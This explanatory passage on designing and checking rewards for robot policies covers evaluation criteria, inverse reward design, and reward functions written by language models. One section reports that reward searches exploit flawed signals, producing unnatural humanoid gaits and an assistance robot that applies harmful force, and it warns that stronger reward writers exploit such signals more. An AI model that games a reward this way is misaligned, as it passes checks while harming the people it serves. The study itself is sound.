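Judging a policy by watching it works only if the evaluators agree on what counts as success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them considered the attempt a failure, and a third considered it a success. They recommend writing detailed criteria beforehand and having someone else apply them, since a newcomer is more likely to notice ambiguities in the wording. An evaluator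 comparing policies also shouldn't know which one is running.

As a last check, designers use a second measure that plays no part in training, such as contact force, smoothness or a list of completed stages. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a pancake-serving policy that succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts but flipped the pancake every time, which shows that the failures came from other steps. A second measure can also reveal that handling is getting rougher as the success rate rises. If designers start choosing policies by this measure, it becomes part of the criterion, and they need a new measure for the check.

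These checks all apply to one version of the criterion, so the designer needs to record which one. McLean and colleagues report that Meta-World's developers replaced its rewards without documenting the change, and that later papers compared results across the two versions. In one published comparison, the algorithm MOORE led Soft Modularization by 88.7 to 71.8 per cent. When McLean and colleagues trained both on the new rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

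### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward that passes every check can still fail in a situation the designer never considered. The method introduced in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training setting, so the reward gives little evidence about what the designer wants in situations that setting didn't contain.

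Let r be a possible intended reward and r̃ the one the designer wrote. Let $V_r(\tilde r)$ be the return, measured by r, of the policy that r̃ produces in the training scenes. The probability of writing r̃ is then

$$P(\tilde r \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta V_r(\tilde r)}}{\sum_{r'} e^{\beta V_r(r')}}$$

The sum covers all the rewards the designer could have written, and β measures how reliably the designer picks a good one. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intention.

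Suppose the designer could have written either of two rewards for the can. The first rewards only success, and the second adds a penalty for bumping the pot. In this invented example, the arm trained with the first reward succeeds in 95 per cent of training episodes and bumps the pot in 40 per cent. With the second, it succeeds in 90 per cent and bumps the pot in 5 per cent. The designer wrote the first, and β is 10.

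- If bumps don't matter, the two policies are worth 0.95 and 0.90, and the designer would write the first reward with probability 0.62.
- If each bump costs 0.5, they are worth 0.75 and 0.875, and the probability is only 0.22.

If both intentions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that bumps matter falls from 50 to 26 per cent. But if no training scene contained a glass, a penalty for breaking glasses would have changed nothing in training. Leaving it out is therefore no evidence of whether the designer cares about broken glasses, and the probability that they do stays at 50 per cent.

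Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use these probabilities to plan cautiously in new situations. For example, the robot could choose the plan with the best worst case across the plausible intentions. If a direct path succeeds 98 per cent of the time but breaks a glass, it scores 0.98 if broken glasses don't matter and 0.48 if breaking one subtracts 0.5. A detour that breaks no glass and succeeds 95 per cent of the time scores 0.95 either way, so the robot takes the detour.

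The method has to represent the glass as something that might matter, and it can make a robot avoid harmless things that are new to it. It also assumes that the written reward works in training. Many of the rewards in Booth and colleagues' study worked in some layouts but not others, which is consistent with that assumption. But 17 per cent failed even in the easy layouts, and the method can treat those only as designer mistakes.

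Two later methods collect more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the method infers the intention behind them all. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes new environments that may expose faults in the current reward. In tests with simulated designers, these environments led to better rewards than ones chosen at random or by apparent difficulty. One useful environment, a nearly empty road with two other cars, looked easy but caused the self-driving car to crash.

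### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now automate much of the trial and error in reward design. In a method called Eureka, a model reads the task description and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy scores best, and asks the model to improve it. In one round on a Meta-World button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89 per cent success and the worst to zero.

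*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods of this kind on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and most searches trained 40 policies. The methods performed similarly. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped. Combining a few simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall.

Each search still needs a criterion for choosing among the rewards. On Meta-World, most of the methods used the benchmark's success flag. On the other benchmarks, they used the reward supplied with the environment, which was hidden from the language model. Two methods used a vision-language model to rate, from frames of the policy's episodes, how fully it completed the task. Selecting on any of these signals adds a second layer of optimization, because the search keeps whichever of 40 policies scores highest. If the signal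 is wrong, a more capable reward writer will find more ways to exploit it.

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. Their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark score on Meta-World (0.78), but only weakly on physical assistance (0.36) and humanoid movement (0.26) tasks. All nine humanoid policies that earned more than 75 per cent of the target reward looked unnatural to the raters. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned comparable rewards, so the supplied reward was at fault, not only the search. In an assistance task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

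A vision-language model doesn't reliably solve this, since force is hard to see. Its ratings were also furthest from the benchmark score for the best policies, where distinguishing between candidates matters most to the search. There were only two raters, both co-authors on the paper, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but the finding of unsafe force doesn't depend on their opinions.

### Revising the criterion for the can

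Suppose the first criterion is that the can's centre comes within 5 centimetres horizontally of a spot to the left of the pot. The spot moves with the pot. The episode ends with a reward of 1 at the first step that meets the criterion, or with a reward of 0 after 200 steps if none does.

The designer first runs a policy that does nothing, finds that the can sometimes starts at the target spot, and removes those scenes. The designer then finds most of the other problems by scoring executions whose outcomes are already known.

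| Execution | Acceptable? | First test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm carries the can to the left of the pot and withdraws | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| The arm does the same on the right | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| A gentle push leaves the can upright | If the can is empty | Passes | Passes |
| The can falls over and rolls to the spot | No | Passes | Fails |
| A hard push sends the can through the spot | No | Passes | Fails |
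| The gripper holds the can above the spot | No | Passes | Fails |
| The arm shoves the pot towards the can | No | Passes | Fails |
| The arm breaks a glass on the way | No | Passes | Passes |

The revised criterion requires all of the following for ten steps in a row:

- The can stands on the table within 5 centimetres of a spot on either side of the pot, and within 10 degrees of upright.
- The gripper is open and at least 5 centimetres from the can.
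- The pot is upright and within 2 centimetres of its starting position.

The policy's observation includes the pot's starting position and the number of good steps so far, because a single image shows neither. The reward is still 1 or 0, without discounting, and the episode ends when the hold is complete.

A simple model can help a designer choose the time limit. Suppose carrying takes 160 steps, including the hold. It succeeds 60 per cent of the time, fails but allows another try 35 per cent of the time, and otherwise ruins the attempt. Pushing takes 100 steps, succeeds 50 per cent of the time, and fails but allows another try 30 per cent of the time. With a limit of 200 steps, the best policy pushes twice if necessary and succeeds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for carrying. With 400 steps, the best policy carries first and pushes only if that fails, which succeeds 83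 per cent of the time. A designer who prefers carrying should therefore choose the longer limit, although the policy may still push.

After training, the designer watches 60 successful attempts and separately records the peak force on the can and pot, how often the arm lifted the can, and whether any other object moved. A person with two camera views could apply the same criterion on a real table.

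The revised criterion still permits many behaviors. The arm can scrape the table, dent the can or break a glass. It can shove the pot aside and push it back before the hold begins. The can may fall over on the eleventh step, and the robot may always choose the same side of the pot. The robot can also push the can the whole way. If the can will be full, the designer should require the gripper to lift it before placing it, and give the policy a memory state that records whether the lift has happened.
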